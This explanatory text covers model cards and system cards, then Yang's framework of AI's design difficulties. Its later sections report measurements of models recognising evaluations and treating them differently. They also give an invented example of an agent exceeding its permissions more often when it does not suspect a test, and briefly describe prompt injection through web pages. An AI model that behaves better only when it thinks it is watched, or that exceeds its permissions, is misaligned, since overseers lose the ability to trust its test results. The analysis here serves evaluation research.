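In the "Factors" section of a model card, developers list the factors that could affect performance and the ones they tested, and explain any difference. The card for a smile detector lists skin type as relevant to face technology but gives no results for it, because the data was not labeled for skin type. A product team can at least see from this that it still needs to test the detector across skin types.

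Mitchell and colleagues also suggested that a digital card would ideally have a slider for the cut-off. With a spam filter, a designer could move it to see how many more genuine messages the filter would lose for each extra piece of spam it caught.

### What one average hides

At the detector's cut-off, all four error rates fall between 4% and 14%. But Mitchell and colleagues found that the detector missed men's smiles more often than women's. Its smile labels were also wrong much more often for older men than for any other group. The table illustrates this pattern with invented numbers for 1,000 photographs, half of which show a smile.

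| Group | People smiling | Smiles missed | People labelled "smiling" | Wrong "smiling" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 240 | 12 (5%) | 240 | 12 (5%) |
| Older women | 60 | 3 (5%) | 60 | 3 (5%) |
| Younger men | 120 | 12 (10%) | 116 | 8 (7%) |
| Older men | 80 | 8 (10%) | 83 | 11 (13%) |
| Everyone | 500 | 35 (7%) | 499 | 34 (7%) |

If a developer published only the smile detector's overall accuracy of 93%, readers would not see that it misses twice as large a share of men's smiles as of women's. Splitting the results by gender reveals this gap, but the developer has to split by gender and age together to show the full problem with older men. About 10% of "smiling" labels are wrong for men overall and for older people overall, compared with 13% for older men.

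Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the need for results on combinations of groups with a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of hiring discrimination. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people as factory workers. But the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men, so neither figure showed how the company treated Black women.

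Smaller groups also produce less certain results, so the card includes confidence intervals. In the invented example, the 95% interval for the rate of wrong "smiling" labels runs from about 8% to 22% for older men and from 2% to 14% for older women. The intervals overlap, so a careful developer would test more photographs of older people before deciding how large the difference is.

The researchers suggest that the detector may suit an app that picks out "fun moments" from a photo collection, where finding smiles matters more than noticing their absence. The separate results for men and women make this less convincing, because such an app would miss 10% of the men's smiles and 5% of the women's. A father might then appear less often than he should in his family's highlights. A designer who knew this could lower the cut-off or make it easy to add missing pictures.

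The paper's other example is a card for a tool that scores online comments for toxicity. The tool's developers tested it on artificial sentences in which they swapped one identity term for another. Version 1 performed poorly on several terms, including "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 treated the terms more equally. A designer still using the version 1 card would therefore prepare for problems that the developers had since reduced. Mitchell and colleagues call for a new card with every release.

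"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges that the format's main weakness is that a card's accuracy depends on the honesty of the people who write it. The paper says cards are unlikely to be standardised enough soon to prevent misleading ones, and recommends outside audits as well.

### What developers fill in

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, adopted the format and displays each model's description under the label "Model card". *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to identify which sections the cards contained.

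| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |
| Citation | 14% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2% | 9% |

Developers were far more likely to describe how they had trained a model than how well it worked or where it failed, although product designers usually need to know more about performance and failures than about training. When developers did complete the evaluation section, they tended to report one result for the whole test set, without the breakdown by group that model cards were mainly invented to provide.

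Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, checked 132 model descriptions from Hugging Face, companies and the code-sharing site GitHub against 22 yes-or-no questions derived from the original proposal. Fewer than half of the descriptions answered 18 of the questions. Only 32% covered situations in which people should not use the model, and 35% discussed ethics. Fewer than 10% explained how the developers dealt with an ethical problem or gave any measurement of one.

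On average, the Hugging Face model cards contained about as much of the recommended information as GitHub descriptions that never mentioned model cards. Cards from companies and GitHub developers who had chosen the format themselves contained more.

A completed section could still be too vague to use. One card described its model as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model", so a reader could infer that it handled Dutch text but not whether that meant news articles or chat messages. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which detects people, bags and faces, was much more precise. It listed problems with objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects more than 20% hidden, and poor light. A designer could turn those limits into instructions on where to mount a camera.

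Newer counts show that cards have become more common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of Hugging Face models had one. In the roughly 1.25 million cards it analysed, the median length was 238 words, and the shortest was 11 characters.

It is less clear whether the contents have improved. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of 100 Hugging Face cards, compared with Liang and colleagues' 15%, but the two studies used different samples and defined a section differently. About 60% of the cards covered uses to avoid. The cards and the documentation for five leading models used 947 different section names between them, which makes it hard to compare models.

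Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, ran an automatic tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads to see how much information it could extract into standard fields. It filled 19.5% of the model-card fields on average, and no more than 50% for any model. It found a licence for 73% of the models but a named dataset for only 39%. These figures probably understate what developers wrote, because the tool can miss information in ordinary prose.

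The length of a model card is also a poor guide to the model's quality. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) compared the cards of 500 models with the models' measured performance and found only a weak positive correlation.

### Whether better cards change anything

Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding a detailed card increases a model's downloads. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and averaged almost 600 words. The team uploaded the cards in two batches a week apart, then compared these models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models whose cards did not change.

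In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, almost the same as the 2.4% for the comparison models. In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 48%, while the comparison models showed no significant change. Liang and colleagues suggest Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads, so it does not easily explain the difference. The experiment leaves the effect on downloads uncertain.

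Downloads are also an odd measure of a card's success, because a card that warned people away from an unsuitable model would reduce downloads while doing what Mitchell and colleagues intended. A better test would be to give designers a choice of models, with and without cards, and check how often they chose one suited to their product.

Bhat and colleagues built DocML to make model cards easier to write. It is an add-on for the notebook software in which many data scientists write and run their code. It displays the card's sections beside the code, explains what belongs in each and warns the author about empty ones before export. It also links parts of the card to the code they describe.

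The team tested DocML with 16 people, all of whom first received information about model cards. Eight used the tool and eight did not. Each person had to choose and document a model, then develop another and update the card. Three of the DocML users added ethical considerations, such as the model's use of race as an input, while nobody in the other group did. With eight people per group, this difference could easily be due to chance, but it fits the recordings, which showed six of the eight DocML users reading the prompts, including those on fairness.

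DocML did not make people better at finding errors. The researchers had planted three inconsistencies between the original card and the code, so each group of eight people could make up to 24 corrections. The DocML users made nine, and the others made ten. Prompts can remind an author to write about a subject, but someone still has to check that the card matches the model.

Language models can now write much of a model card. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, tested two tools. One rearranges an existing card into the original template, and the other drafts a new card from a model's files and research paper. Of 48 drafts, 54% were entirely correct, and the rest typically had an error in one section. The research paper was the most useful source. The drafts differed most from human-written cards in sections that required judgement, such as caveats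 and recommendations.

The 48 models were all popular and already had cards of at least 1,000 words, so the drafting tool would probably do worse on an obscure model with no paper. It also cannot supply results for tests that nobody ran. If a developer never measured errors by age or skin type, an automatic draft may include a heading for those results with nothing under it. Automation works better when software also takes the measurements. Liang and colleagues found that model-building tools had generated about 85% of the environmental impact sections, which included estimates of carbon emissions.

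### From model cards to system cards

For general-purpose models, developers now often publish a system card instead of a model card. OpenAI published one for its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 and another for GPT-4 in 2023. The new name reflects that people now use these models as part of a larger system. A chatbot's behaviour, for example, depends on the model, its instructions and filters that block certain requests.

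Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows why the distinction matters. Both products use the same model. Fable is available to everyone and has safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can access it directly. A card about the model alone would describe the two identically, even though one may refuse a request that the other accepts. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

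The system card for version 5.1 follows much of the original template. Anthropic identifies the developer, date and version, explains who can use each product, and reports test results. It also qualifies some of its conclusions, much as Mitchell and colleagues' section on caveats requires. Bias, the original card's main concern, is now one of many subjects covered by the safeguard tests.

The largest additions concern serious harm. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic also tests whether the model could speed up AI research and whether it can break into computer systems. METR, an outside group of AI safety researchers, ran its own tests on AI research and reached consistent results. Anthropic raised its estimate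 of the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The 2018 template had a heading for risks and harms, but its two examples have only a few sentences under "Ethical considerations".

The card for the next version follows a similar plan. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card's sections on training, dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, safeguards and the safety of agents. One part covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as a web page, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. This is useful to the designer of an email assistant, because strangers can send the assistant text. The card also assesses the model's welfare, a subject that would not arise for a simpler system such as a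 smile detector.

### What a product designer still has to find out

Designers cannot learn from a system card how often the model will fail in a particular product. Suppose an insurance company wants to use a model to summarise claims letters. A high score in coding or scientific reasoning is some evidence that the model is capable, but the company cannot infer from it how often a summary will give the wrong amount of money, because that depends on the letters, the instructions and how the product checks the result. The company has to test the model on a sample of its own letters. Until then, its designers face capability uncertainty, meaning they are unsure what the system can do and how well.

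The same is true of refusals. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin in cybersecurity and warns that Fable 5.1's filters will therefore block some harmless requests. It reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but expects the filters to trigger more often than Claude Opus 5's. This is the same trade-off as in the spam filter, except that Anthropic has chosen the cut-off for everyone. A company teaching network security needs to know how many of its students' legitimate questions the filters will block, which depends on what the students ask. Its designers would need to measure that themselves and decide what to show a student whose question is blocked.

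A designer should also check whether the tested model is the one they will use. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that developers state whether their published results came from a version other than the released one, and whether they ran tests they did not report. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes a system card that developers keep updating after release to record each hazard and its remedy across versions. This record would help a team decide whether it can remove a warning from its product after an update.

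Laws in Europe and California now require some of this documentation. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and to explain their capabilities and limits to companies that build on them. Many open-source models are exempt. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report with each new one, including its intended uses and any restrictions. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A system card can satisfy the Californian requirement. The European requirement is probably more useful to designers because the information goes to the companies building products, although developers do not have to publish it.

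### Why the format strains

A statement of intended uses works well when a model does one thing. PeopleNet's developers could name the objects it detects and the conditions under which it fails. But people ask a general-purpose model for legal letters, recipes, computer programs and marriage advice, and no developer can list every such task, let alone test the model on all of them. Developers can more easily list prohibited uses. Designers can learn from that list what they may not build, but little about which permitted products will work.

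Error rates are also harder to define for models that write text. The smile detector has two possible answers and each photograph has one correct label, so developers can simply count its mistakes. Two good letters of complaint may share hardly any sentences, and a third may be well written but include a false claim. Developers need a rule for judging each kind of output, and the score depends partly on that rule.

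The result can also change with the wording of the request or the randomness in the model's word choice. For this reason, *Position* (2026) proposes "Fairness Cards" that document the test as well as the model. Developers would report which families of prompts they used, how much the results varied between random runs, and how often the model refused to answer. Refusals matter for fairness because a model could avoid biased answers about one group by declining to discuss it, which would leave those users without help.

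Published results may also make a model look safer than it is if the model can recognise a test. A smile detector processes a test photograph like any other, but a language model may detect an artificial situation and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

Anthropic checked records of automated behaviour tests of Mythos 5.2 for signs that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. A reviewer used tools for reading the model's internal states, and a judge then scored each record from 1 to 10, with 6 or higher meaning that this had happened. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the records scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

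The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. This is compatible with Anthropic's lower figure, which counts only cases in which the suspicion also affected what the model did.

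Neither percentage measures whether suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The LessWrong contributor cheema criticises Anthropic's system card for offering little or no estimate of this effect. The problem probably matters more when testing whether an agent will exceed its permissions than when testing whether a program runs correctly. An agent could hold back while it thinks someone is watching, whereas a model that suspects a coding test still has to write working code.

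Developers could partly address this by splitting results according to whether the model suspected a test, much as Mitchell and colleagues split them by age and gender. In an invented set of 1,000 trials, an agent suspects a test in 960 and exceeds its permissions in 10 of those. It also exceeds them in 2 of the other 40. The overall rate is 1.2%, but the rate when the agent doesn't suspect a test is 5%, and a designer deciding whether to let it send emails unsupervised would want to know the 5% figure. That estimate would be very rough because it rests on only 40 trials, and each additional trial without suspicion would take about 25 trials to obtain.

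## The argument that AI's distinctive difficulties must be identified first

Interaction designers have always worked with technology that fails in unplanned ways. Phones lose their signal, sensors get dirty, and people press buttons in an order the designer didn't expect. Limiting the harm from such failures is an ordinary part of the job, so it isn't obvious that AI deserves separate treatment. Yang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked in a 2020 paper what is different about AI.

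Yang (2021), in *SIGCHI Outstanding Dissertation Award*, asks what predictive models, computer vision and language processing have in common that makes them seem so hard to design with. These technologies work in rather different ways. If they shared no such characteristic, designers would have little reason to treat "AI" as a single problem and could learn about each technology separately.

### The argument in steps

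The paper and Yang's dissertation, *Profiling Artificial Intelligence as a Material for User Experience Design*, support an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers routinely work with complex technologies and limit the damage when these fail.
2. They nevertheless have persistent trouble with AI, for example with errors they cannot predict.
3. Complexity in general therefore does not explain the trouble, and something about AI must.
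4. Two properties explain it: uncertainty about what an AI system can do, and the complexity of what it might produce.
5. AI systems have these properties to very different degrees. Current design methods work best on systems with little of either and worst on systems with a great deal of both.
6. A remedy that suits one AI system may therefore do little for another.
7. So the first step towards solving AI's design problems systematically is to work out what makes AI difficult to design with.

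The conclusion is close to the wording of Yang's dissertation, which calls identifying AI's distinctive difficulties "a critical first step". The sixth step is a reconstruction from Yang's argument that separating AI's own challenges from routine ones helps researchers and toolmakers deal with them "in a targeted fashion". Targeting matters only if an untargeted remedy would often fail.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. If designers' difficulties with AI had only two causes, a team could predict which difficulties it would meet in a product it had not yet built. A list of a dozen unrelated causes would still be worth making, but it would help little with the next product.

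### Where the evidence comes from

Yang and colleagues did not run an experiment. They collected cases of people sketching and prototyping AI products, and looked for a pattern that would account for the difficulties. Yang and colleagues drew the cases from their own design projects, their studies of working designers, and a workshop and a course they had taught. They also reviewed earlier research, in which designers reported five main difficulties:

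- understanding what AI can and cannot do
- thinking of new uses for it
- prototyping and testing, which may require releasing a real system
- designing suitable interactions, including worries about ethics
- working with AI engineers, which means finding some, agreeing on a way of working and learning to use the same words

Researchers had already proposed remedies. Some wanted to teach designers more about the technology or help them explore data. Others proposed tools for playing with AI and judging its output, or a design process specific to AI. Yang and colleagues thought this work had focused more on how AI functions than on what it can and can't do.

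One of the team's earlier studies gives a reason to doubt that technical training is what designers mainly lack. For *Investigating How Experienced UX Designers Effectively Work with Machine Learning*, Yang, Scuito and colleagues interviewed 13 designers with many years of experience working on products that use machine learning. The designers did not see themselves as experts in the technology and did not think learning more about it would make them better designers. They had all built careers without that knowledge, though, so their answers may not apply to beginners.

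A synthesis of this kind can show that designers run into a difficulty and suggest a cause, but it can't measure how common the difficulty is.

The team also needed to define AI, and acknowledged that its boundary is "disputed and continuously evolving" even among AI researchers. They defined it as computer systems that interpret external data, learn from it, and use what they have learned to achieve particular goals "through flexible adaptation". A tax calculator falls outside this definition however many rules it contains, because programmers wrote all of them. Someone patient enough could work out what the calculator will do by reading its rules, whereas people mostly have to try a system that learned its behaviour from data to find out what it will do.

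### Capability uncertainty

According to Yang and colleagues, designers are least sure what an AI system can do, and how well, during early ideation. Studying existing products helps only so far, because engineers may be able to build capabilities that no product has yet. What AI can do for a particular problem becomes clearer only once the team has a working system, and by then it has already chosen its idea.

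Designers working for a clinic that loses hours to missed appointments might propose a model that predicts which patients will not turn up, so that a receptionist can call them. The idea would be excellent if the model could identify 80% of these patients with few false alarms, but if it could identify only 30%, the receptionist would do better to call everyone who has an expensive appointment. The designers cannot know how well the model will perform until someone trains one on the clinic's records, and the clinic may not want to pay for that without knowing whether the idea is any good.

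*Towards A Process Model for Co-Creating AI Experiences* (2021) explains the problem by comparing AI with radio-frequency tags, small chips that a reader can detect at a short distance. Because the tags already exist, a designer can measure their signal strength, how much information they hold and how quickly a reader picks them up before designing with them. An AI model often doesn't exist when design begins, and its properties will depend on data and training that the team chooses partly to suit the design. The designers need to know what the model can do before they decide what they want, but the engineers can't build the model until they know what the designers want.

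A working prototype reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it, because people will use the system in varied conditions, with different accents, lighting and spelling. Yang and colleagues consider it difficult, but fundamental to good design, to anticipate how capable the system will be in those conditions.

Ordinary user tests are also too small to reveal moderately rare errors. Suppose five people use a feature a total of 20 times, and it works every time. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. The team would need about 300 uses without a failure to bring that limit down to 1%. This may not matter for a feature whose errors do little harm, but a designer deciding whether to let the feature act without asking needs to know which figure is closer to the truth.

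The uncertainty also makes it harder for designers to work with engineers. An engineer can tell a designer how long a battery lasts, but can only guess how well an untrained model will perform, and may need the designer's help to decide what counts as good performance.

### Output complexity

Output complexity depends on how many different outputs a system can produce and how hard they are to list or simulate. A designer working on a camera's face detection can draw every case in four sketches, because the camera either marks a face or doesn't, and is either right or wrong. Yang and colleagues contrast this with systems such as route recommendation and Apple's voice assistant Siri, which are harder to sketch and prototype because they have many possible outputs.

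The number of possible outputs grows very quickly with the number of choices. A route with 20 junctions and two choices at each has more than a million possible versions. An email reply of ten words, each chosen from 1,000, has 10³⁰. Nearly all of those replies would be nonsense, but no designer can go through them to find the sensible ones and then pick out those that are rude.

During ideation, designers usually draw several quite different versions of an idea and compare them. When each version could behave in countless ways, a drawing shows one convenient example, often the one the designer had in mind when proposing that version. Prototypes have the same bias. In user tests, five people may see five different sets of outputs, so a problem that only one of them reports could be rare or could affect a fifth of all users.

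The designer of an ordinary form can tell an engineer what should appear after every possible entry. This is impossible for a system that writes email replies, so its designer has to describe what makes a reply acceptable, perhaps with good and bad examples. The engineer may then find that two of the requirements, such as being brief and being warm, conflict.

Either difficulty can occur without the other. A classifier for photographs of skin has few possible outputs, but its capability at a particular hospital is uncertain until someone tests it on that hospital's patients. A well-tested route planner may be very reliable and still produce far more routes than anyone could draw. The difficulties are much worse together, because a team that cannot list a system's possible outputs cannot easily measure how often the system is wrong.

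### The four levels

Yang and colleagues combine the two properties into four levels of AI system. Level 1 systems, which they call probabilistic, learn from a self-contained set of data and produce a small, fixed set of outputs. Examples include face detection and hate speech detection. Level 4 systems are evolving and adaptive. They continue to learn from new data after release and produce open-ended outputs that "resist abstraction". Examples include search engines, programs that rank news feeds, recommender systems and automated email replies.

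The dissertation describes Levels 2 and 3 as intermediate, and Yang and colleagues' discussion of prototyping suggests where the line between them falls. They think simulators with fixed rules work for Levels 1 and 2, and they group Levels 3 and 4 as "living" systems that change with their users. On that reading, a Level 2 system has stopped learning by the time people use it but has more varied output than a simple classifier, as a route planner might. A Level 3 system keeps learning but has less open-ended output than a Level 4 system. A spam filter that learns from every message its user reports would probably belong at Level 3, even though it only sorts messages into two folders.

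Yang and colleagues find that Level 1 systems pose no particular challenge in understanding what the AI can do, thinking of feasible uses, prototyping or working with engineers. This is a strong claim, because a spam filter or a smile detector can cause a lot of trouble. It is more plausible if it means that designers can handle the trouble with familiar methods. The smile detector made more mistakes about some groups than others, but its developers could count those mistakes and report them on a card so that a designer could plan for them.

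Level 4 systems cause difficulties in all four activities. The table gives invented examples about a feature that drafts email replies and learns from what its user does with them.

| Activity | Difficulty at Level 4 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding what the AI can do | Designers struggle to anticipate what it will do reliably, and when and how it will fail | It answers meeting requests well, then sends a cheerful reply to news of a death |
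| Thinking of new, feasible uses | Designers find it hard to imagine new uses for a complex tool | The team proposes ever faster replies and never considers helping people write in a second language |
| Prototyping and testing | Performance changes as people use the system | A test in March does not describe the product in June |
| Working with engineers | The team must work out how use will affect performance, how to reduce errors and biases, and how to detect errors from users' behaviour | A user deletes a draft, and nobody knows whether it was bad or the user decided to telephone instead |

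The levels classify systems, not techniques, so the same technique can appear at more than one level. A company could train a spam filter once and leave it unchanged, or let it keep learning from each user. A team can therefore make its job easier by simplifying the design. If the email feature chose from 20 replies written by its designers, they could check every reply and remove any that might offend. Users would get less help with unusual messages, but that may be a worthwhile trade-off for a first release.

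### Why a simulator stops working

A rule-based simulator lets a designer test an AI product without training a model. For a camera that detects faces, the designer writes rules such as "when a face appears, draw a box around it, but miss one face in ten", and test users see a prototype that behaves much like the finished camera. This is cheaper than having a hidden person operate the prototype, and the designer can change the error rate between sessions to learn how many missed faces people will tolerate.

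Fixed rules can simulate a system that has stopped learning, because its behaviour depends only on the user's current input. A route planner would need more rules than a camera, but someone could write enough for a useful test. If the system learns from use, its behaviour also depends on every earlier interaction. Suppose a film app makes ten suggestions and the viewer accepts or rejects each one. There are 1,024 possible sequences of answers, and the eleventh suggestion could be different after each. Most such apps also learn from other viewers, so a realistic simulator would have to simulate them too.

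Users change too. A viewer who is shown a row of horror films may watch another one because it is there, and the app then counts this as further evidence that the viewer likes horror. Designers can't use a simulator to find out whether their app will do this, because the simulator's rules contain only what they already believe about how the app and the viewer will influence each other.

Wizard-of-Oz prototypes, in which a hidden person simulates the AI, have related weaknesses. *fAIlureNotes* (2023) warns that they can be too optimistic and miss details of how the AI works or the range of outputs it might produce. The hidden person could in principle adapt to a user over several weeks, but would need to learn the way the model does, which is harder than imitating its errors for an afternoon.

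Yang concludes that researchers should treat data-driven AI as "living socio-technical systems", in which the software and its users change each other. She compares this to the earlier move from desktop to ubiquitous computing, in which computers spread into everyday objects and places. Yang and colleagues also point to research on software for sharing knowledge at work, whose use changes with how employees behave, how they deal with each other and the organisation around them. Researchers had already looked for ways to prototype such software. For the film app, researchers following this approach would probably give a small group a working version for several weeks and observe how their viewing changed, which takes far more time and work than an hour-long test with paper screens.

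### Early difficulties and late guidance

*fAIlureNotes* recounts how Yang and colleagues mapped designers' challenges onto the "double diamond", a diagram of the Design Council's four stages of the design process. The challenges include explaining what AI can and cannot do, sketching a variety of interactions and anticipating unpredictable behaviour. Several arise well before there is a product to inspect.

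Much of the published guidance applies later in the design process. Microsoft's 18 guidelines are the clearest case, because Amershi and colleagues deliberately kept rules that people could check in an interface. A team needs at least a sketch of an AI feature to judge whether users can easily dismiss it, so that rule is of little use to a team wondering whether AI could help with missed appointments at all. Google's guidebook starts earlier, with users' needs and data, but the practitioners who used it wanted help even earlier.

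*Keeping Designers in the Loop* (2019) describes surveys by Dove and colleagues in which many UX designers struggled to understand what AI could do, and typically joined projects towards the end, after others had chosen the functions and algorithms. By then, somebody has usually decided whether the system will keep learning and how open-ended its output will be, which largely determines its level. A designer who joins afterwards can add an undo button to the email feature, but may be too late to suggest the 20 approved replies.

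This timing supports diagnosing the difficulty first, since a team that knew what causes it could consider it while decisions were still open. The timing alone does not settle the case, because another possible response to late guidance is to write guidance for the early stages, as Google did. But whoever writes it has to know what to warn people about, and "find out what the AI can do" is poor advice if nobody can find out until the team has built it. Better advice would depend on the system. A team building a classifier could train a rough model on a small sample and count its errors, while a team building a system that will learn from its users would also have to plan how to watch for changes after release.

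### From design methods to guidelines

Yang's dissertation claims that, across the four levels, current design methods are most effective at "eliciting, addressing, and evaluating" the problems of Level 1 systems and least effective for Level 4. Yang tried the framework on a tool that advises doctors and on software that generates text, as examples of the two extremes. The abstracts of the paper and the dissertation do not mention interaction guidelines, so using the levels to criticise Microsoft's list extends the claim beyond what the abstracts state.

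Yang and colleagues' levels don't imply that the guidelines are wrong for complex systems. A guideline such as "Support efficient correction" describes what a finished product should allow, not how to design it, so it can be good advice for a Level 4 system even if nobody knows how to prototype one. Yang and colleagues list search engines, recommender systems and news feeds as Level 4 examples, and Microsoft's evaluators found the guidelines relevant to products of each type.

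AI's distinctive difficulties imply that designers will find it harder to follow the guidelines and to check whether they have succeeded. The 2019 evaluators had this kind of trouble when they used heuristic evaluation, a design method, to judge Guideline 14, on cautious updates, in a single session.

Microsoft Research's *How to better design AI* acknowledges that the usual design tools can't always meet the demands of AI-infused systems, which it calls "intrinsically dynamic and unpredictable", and concludes that designers need updated guidance. Yang and Microsoft therefore agree on much about AI and differ mainly over what to do first. Microsoft has good reason to start with rules because it has products to release soon, while a researcher who wants to build better prototyping tools has good reason to start with the causes of AI's difficulties.

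### What later researchers did with the diagnosis

Several later papers accept the two difficulties and propose ways to reduce them. *fAIlureNotes* presents a tool that lets designers repeatedly try out a computer vision model early in a project, note where it fails and plan for those failures. This addresses capability uncertainty directly if a model already exists. *Examining Autocompletion as a Basic Concept for Interaction with Generative AI* (2022) suggests building on autocompletion, which people know from phone keyboards. Autocompletion usually offers several results, so one bad result does less harm, and it often ranks them by probability, which may give users an idea of how certain the AI is. Users can also learn what the system does by changing what they type and seeing how the suggestions change.

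In *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*, Subramonyam and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues on how AI differs from conventional software, and add their own argument that designers and engineers should therefore share unfinished details. *An Interaction Design Toolkit for Physical Task Guidance with Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses the four levels more directly, and attributes the difficulty of Level 4 to continuous learning and adaptive outputs.

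Some researchers have divided the problem differently. *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (2021) compares familiar concerns in human-computer interaction with new ones and identifies seven main issues, including ethics and keeping humans in control. This list covers more than Yang's two properties but is less useful for predicting which issues will affect a given product. UXmatters' *What Puts the Design in AI Behavior Part 4* (2026) distinguishes only between bounded systems, where designers can decide in advance how the product should fit its circumstances, and unbounded ones, where they cannot anticipate or fully control the range of outcomes. This distinction is close to output complexity and easier to remember than four levels, but it would not separate a system that keeps learning from one that only produces a lot of text.

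*Participatory AI* (2025) points out that a probabilistic model can give different outputs for identical inputs, which is easy to confuse with learning. A chatbot may answer the same question in two ways within a minute, even though the model has not changed. A designer who saw this in a test could wrongly conclude that the system was adapting to the user, and might then spend weeks studying long-term use when repeating the question 50 times would have been enough.

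Muralikumar (2025), in *From Research to UX Practice*, attributes AI's distinct challenges to its probabilistic nature, its technical complexity and a lack of precedent. Unlike anything in Yang's framework, the lack of precedent should fade with time. Designers now have years of experience with autocompletion and recommendations, and can copy what worked. More examples would also help a team designing an assistant that learns from its users, but the team would still have to find out how the assistant changes once people start using it.

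## Testing the argument on two products and against its critics

Yang's dissertation, *Profiling Artificial Intelligence as a Material for User Experience Design*, applies the four levels to two products that Yang helped design. A decision aid for heart specialists represents Level 1, the simplest kind of AI system, and a writing assistant that generates text represents Level 4, the most complex. If the levels are right, ordinary design methods should have worked well for the decision aid and badly for the writing assistant.

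### A decision aid for heart specialists

A ventricular assist device is an implanted mechanical pump that does part of a failing heart's work. For many patients who cannot have a transplant, it offers the only chance of a longer life, but many die soon after the operation. A model that predicts how a patient will fare with the pump could help doctors decide who should get one. *Unremarkable AI* (Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman, 2019) reports that almost all such tools had failed in practice over the previous 30 years, mostly because they did not fit the way clinicians work.

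Field research, a standard design method, showed what a better fit would require. An earlier study at hospitals that implant the pumps found that senior doctors made decisions on ward rounds and in corridors, while nurses, social workers and coordinators used the computers. The doctors also thought most cases were routine. For both reasons, they were unlikely to open a separate program for a prediction.

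The designers therefore put the prediction where doctors would see it anyway. They designed the tool to take information from medical records and produce the slides for the weekly meeting about possible implants. A small chart in the corner of each slide shows the patient's predicted chance of survival. Doctors can ignore the chart if they agree with it, but if they disagree, everyone in the room can see the conflict. A nurse with doubts can also point to the chart instead of contradicting a surgeon.

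Yang and colleagues took slides about invented patients to three hospitals, interviewed 17 clinicians and had the slides presented at two of the hospitals' meetings. None of the clinicians objected to seeing a prediction there. Nurses and coordinators liked the slides because they often doubted that the doctors listened to them. One senior doctor saw the value of a model built on thousands of cases, saying, "I'm looking at 100 and overweighting the last three I saw."

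The test could not show whether doctors would reconsider when the chart contradicted their judgment. Clinicians responded to each invented patient with a long silence and said they could not judge a case without meeting the patient. Given the same survival estimate, some thought the pump would be futile and others wanted to implant it immediately. Clinicians also asked which risk factors they could treat. The model could not identify these, because a factor that predicts death does not necessarily cause it.

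Testing with real patients would have solved some of these problems, but the hospitals did not allow predictions about patients still awaiting a treatment decision. Clinicians wanted trials of the model first, and the researchers could not run those trials without a design that already worked.

This experience is hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper's finding that Level 1 systems pose no particular challenge in prototyping. Yang could reply that the obstacle was medicine and not AI, since a new drug also needs trials before doctors rely on it. That is a fair point about access to patients, but it doesn't settle whether a Level 1 system's capability is known. The dissertation defines these systems as having "known capability", but people can still be unsure how well a system with few outputs works. One of the three hospitals had already used a prediction model validated in five randomised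 trials, and dropped it after a year when two journal articles reported that its probabilities were badly wrong.

### A writing assistant

In *Sketching NLP*, Yang, Cranshaw and colleagues (2019) describe how they designed writing assistance for a document editor. (NLP is natural language processing, the handling of human language by computers.) They began in the usual way, by studying how people write. Eighteen people recorded their screens for 40 minutes while working on their own documents, then talked through what they had done. The team learned, for example, that most participants outlined what they wanted to say before working on how to say it.

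The designers then came up with 19 ideas, but the language researchers on the team thought none of them was technically promising. The researchers said, only half joking, that the ideas needed "ten more years". One idea was to rewrite a passage in a more positive tone, which a researcher thought would require 50 million pairs of example sentences. Today anyone can ask a chatbot to do it. When the designers asked what was feasible, the researchers replied that it depended on the data, which the designers did not have the resources to collect for every idea. Capability uncertainty therefore affected the experts as well as the designers.

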